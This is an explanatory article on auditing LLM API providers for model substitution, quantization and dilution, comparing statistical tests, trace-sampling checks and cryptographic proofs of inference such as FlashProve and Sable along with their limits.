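Suppose the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. If the provider's model answers "red" 60 percent of the time and "blue" 40 percent, and the copy gives each answer half the time, the result is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. Matching models would give a value near zero. To see whether 0.02 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least that much.

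Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test detected distortions such as quantization at a median rate of 77 percent, using about 10 answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights.

Detecting smaller differences requires many more answers. With a single prompt, an auditor needs nearly 400 answers from each side to tell a 60–40 split from an even one, assuming an 80 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. For a 51–49 split, the auditor needs about 39,000 from each side, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gap. A provider can exploit this by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model, which shrinks a gap of 10 points to 1.

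*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this partial replacement "dilution". *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect it by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. An honest provider's choice of temperature (a setting that controls randomness) or system prompt (hidden instructions added to each request) tends to shift all the answers, while dilution adds a few odd ones. But a quantized copy behaves so much like the original that it may give very few odd answers.

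Providers may also notice an auditor who sends the same prompt hundreds of times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that can work with one answer per prompt. The auditor generates several answers with a trusted copy of the model, scores them along with the provider's answer, and records where the provider's answer ranks. If the models match, every rank should be equally common over many prompts.

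### What recent audits catch and miss

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to detect quantization. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared quantized models with the full-precision originals on four benchmarks and found generally similar scores. A provider that doesn't disclose its sampling temperature can also blame a slightly low score on the temperature.

System prompts cause the opposite problem. *AgentProv* (2026) found that they can make text-based tests produce false reports of substitution by honest providers. Its own test checks which tool a model chooses, because small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice. It told the two models apart in all 630 pairs of checkpoints tested. However, small changes to the weights may not affect the choice either, so the result doesn't show that the test would catch a lightly edited model.

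An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can use the developer's service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) does this to check resellers, using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The comparison can't reveal a change the developer made to that service.

These tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 459 random prompts have about a 0.05 percent chance of including it, by the sampling formula with prompts in place of chunks, and an attacker can choose a far rarer phrase. A provider can also prepare for the audit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites GhostPrint, a study in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass tests that identify models by their answers.

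### Numerical noise on honest servers

Two honest servers can give different answers to the same prompt even with the randomness turned off. The number of requests a GPU processes together can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. *MarginGate* (2026) explains that if the top two scores are close, this can change which token the model picks. The rest of the answer may then be completely different. In mixture-of-experts models, other customers' requests can also affect which experts a token uses, according to *DiFR* (2025).

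The effect on benchmark scores can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran the same models with different batch sizes and types and numbers of GPUs. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points. (The test has only 30 problems, so that is fewer than two of them.)

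This noise limits how sensitive a test can be. The auditor has to set the alarm threshold above the differences between honest servers, so the test will miss any change to the weights that has a smaller effect.

Fixing the setup removes much of the noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got results identical to the last bit by keeping the GPU model, the software, the number format and the way the model was split across GPUs the same. Changing the other requests in the batch still generally changed the results. An auditor who can reproduce a provider's setup, including the batch, can check that the results match exactly, but customers usually don't know these details.

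### Opening a random path through the computation

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, ask the provider for evidence from inside the model. Each neuron j produces a number aⱼ, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer:

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and φ is a fixed function. The list of all activations for one query is known as the trace. The customer already has a trusted Merkle root of the weights, and the check has four steps:

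1. The provider runs the query and sends the answer with a Merkle root of the trace.
2. The customer replies with a random number, which selects one output neuron, then one of the neurons that feed it, and so on back to the input.
3. For every neuron on this path, the provider reveals its activation, the activations feeding into it and the weights between them, with inclusion proofs.
4. The customer recalculates each activation on the path and rejects the answer if any is wrong.

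As in any sampling check, the provider must commit to the trace before it learns the path. The path passes through every layer and ends at the input, which the customer knows. Checking a full path works better than checking a single random neuron because two models often behave alike in their early layers.

The security argument depends on trace separation, the assumption that two models with substantially different answers also have substantially different traces. Let ε_sep be the chance that this assumption fails for a query, and ε_tst the chance that the path test misses traces that do differ. A provider that runs the wrong model and commits to that model's real trace escapes detection with probability at most ε_sep + ε_tst. The guarantee doesn't cover a model whose answers are close to the original's, or a provider that makes up a trace.

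Anchuri and colleagues tested the assumption on the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weight matrices differ by about 5 percent on average. The mean gap between their activations was 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks and 0.267 in the last. Quantizing to 8 bits typically changes the weights by only about 1 percent, so an 8-bit copy would probably be harder to detect. They also tried to forge activations by gradient descent, and the smallest gap in about 3.5 million paths was 0.373.

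These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure the distance from the correct model's activations, which the customer doesn't have. The customer checks only that each activation follows from the ones before it. Suppose a provider alters one layer and computes the later layers with the correct weights. Every later activation may be far from its correct value but will still pass the customer's check, so the customer can detect the change only at the altered layer.

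A provider that alters a single neuron is even harder to catch. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that one random path detects such a change with a probability of at most 1/N, where N is the number of neurons in the widest layer. Llama-2-7B gives a score to each of 32,000 possible tokens, and raising one score is enough to change the answer. A random path starts at that score once in 32,000 times, so a 99 percent chance of detection requires about 147,000 paths. The customer could always start from the winning token, but the provider could then alter one of the 4,096 or more neurons in an earlier layer. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

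The method's main attraction is that it requires little computation. On an RTX 3090, committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 MB and took 12 milliseconds to check. An auditor can therefore repeat the check on thousands of queries, which makes it useful against a provider that routinely serves a very different model. In that case, it gives good evidence that the provider computed with the committed weights, but it gives much weaker evidence against a deliberate forger. Each proof also reveals some of the weights, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

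### Rerunning the model in one pass

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for networks in which strangers run models for one another. Other members of the network hold the weights and can rerun the work. A verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one at a time. The server that ran the model commits to its intermediate results in Merkle trees, and the verifier compares its own results with the server's at random positions, allowing for small differences between GPUs. The check requires at least one honest verifier.

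Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1 percent of the computation needed for inference, based on dividing the number of prompt tokens by the total number of tokens. That formula gives 1 percent for 10 prompt tokens and 990 answer tokens, but it can give 90 percent for a long document with a short answer. It also doesn't match the method, because the verifier processes the answer as well as the prompt.

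The 1 percent figure may still be about right for a single request. An A6000 takes 18 milliseconds to read a 14 GB model's weights and must read them for each token it generates, so generating 990 tokens takes at least 18 seconds. Processing all 1,000 tokens together takes about 14 trillion operations, or 0.14 seconds at 100 trillion operations per second. Processing tokens together saves less on a busy server, which already uses each read of the weights for many customers.

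A match shows that the server's results agree, within the tolerance, with those computed from the verifier's weights. This is stronger evidence than similar answers would be, but a small enough change to the weights could still pass.

### Proving every step

A cryptographic proof of inference covers the whole computation instead of a sample. The provider writes each step as equations between integers and produces a proof that all of them hold for the committed weights, the prompt and the answer. The customer can check the proof without the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof. Even a provider that invents its own trace has only a negligible chance of passing this check, which is not true of trace sampling.

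In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system for language models, with *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), from the same month, presents a system that covers longer texts but doesn't hide the weights completely. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, an older system that Anchuri and colleagues timed for their own comparison.

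| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
| GPU | RTX 3090 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Proving time | 388 s for one inference | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | about 9 s per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 |
| Proof size | 183 KB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Checking time on a CPU | 2.4 s (processor not specified) | 19 s | 17 s |
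| Zero-knowledge | yes | no | yes |

FlashProve's 9 seconds is an average, and a batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the work. Even so, progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

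Proving every answer would still be very expensive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times the GPU time vLLM needs to process the same text, and 94 times at the heaviest load. At 110 tokens per second per H100, a service handling a billion tokens a day would need about 105 H100s just for the proofs. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which may be acceptable for auditing selected answers.

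The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one generated token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting covers every token in an answer but accepts some that weren't the top choice. According to Solberg, FlashProve would also accept an answer the provider had cut short, whereas Sable checks every token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops.

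Neither proof shows by itself that the provider committed to the right weights. Sable's commitment is an ordinary Merkle root, so if a model is open, anyone can convert its weights in the same way and recompute the root. Sable can therefore show that an answer came from the published weights after conversion. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, takes 39 minutes to prepare and lasts for about 16 million requests. Customers can use it to confirm that they are getting the model an auditor tested, but linking that model to a particular file requires other evidence.

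### The integer version is a different model

Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve replace the floating-point model with an integer version. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the BF16 model at 86.3 percent of positions. These differences don't necessarily make the answers much worse. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

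For FlashProve, the top token choices of the integer model and ordinary floating-point inference differed at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions in two sets of text. If differences were independent at a rate of 6.8 percent, fewer than one 100-token answer in 1,000 would match at every token. Consistent with this estimate, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers from floating-point inference fully matched the integer model. A provider that wants to prove its exact answers therefore has to serve the integer model.

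*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the floating-point computation, with an allowance for rounding at each step. The provider commits to the full computation before it learns which parts the proof will cover. At the default settings, each group of checks samples 105 items and is meant to catch a provider that gets at least half of the computation wrong. The probability that such a provider escapes detection is at most 2^−105 per attempt, or 2^−41 if it tries 2^64 times.

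A provider that gets just under half of the computation wrong can pass every time. Lowering the limit to 10 percent raises the number of samples per group from 105 to 691 and requires about 6.6 times as much work to produce a proof. Song's prototype already took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, at a weaker security level than in this example.
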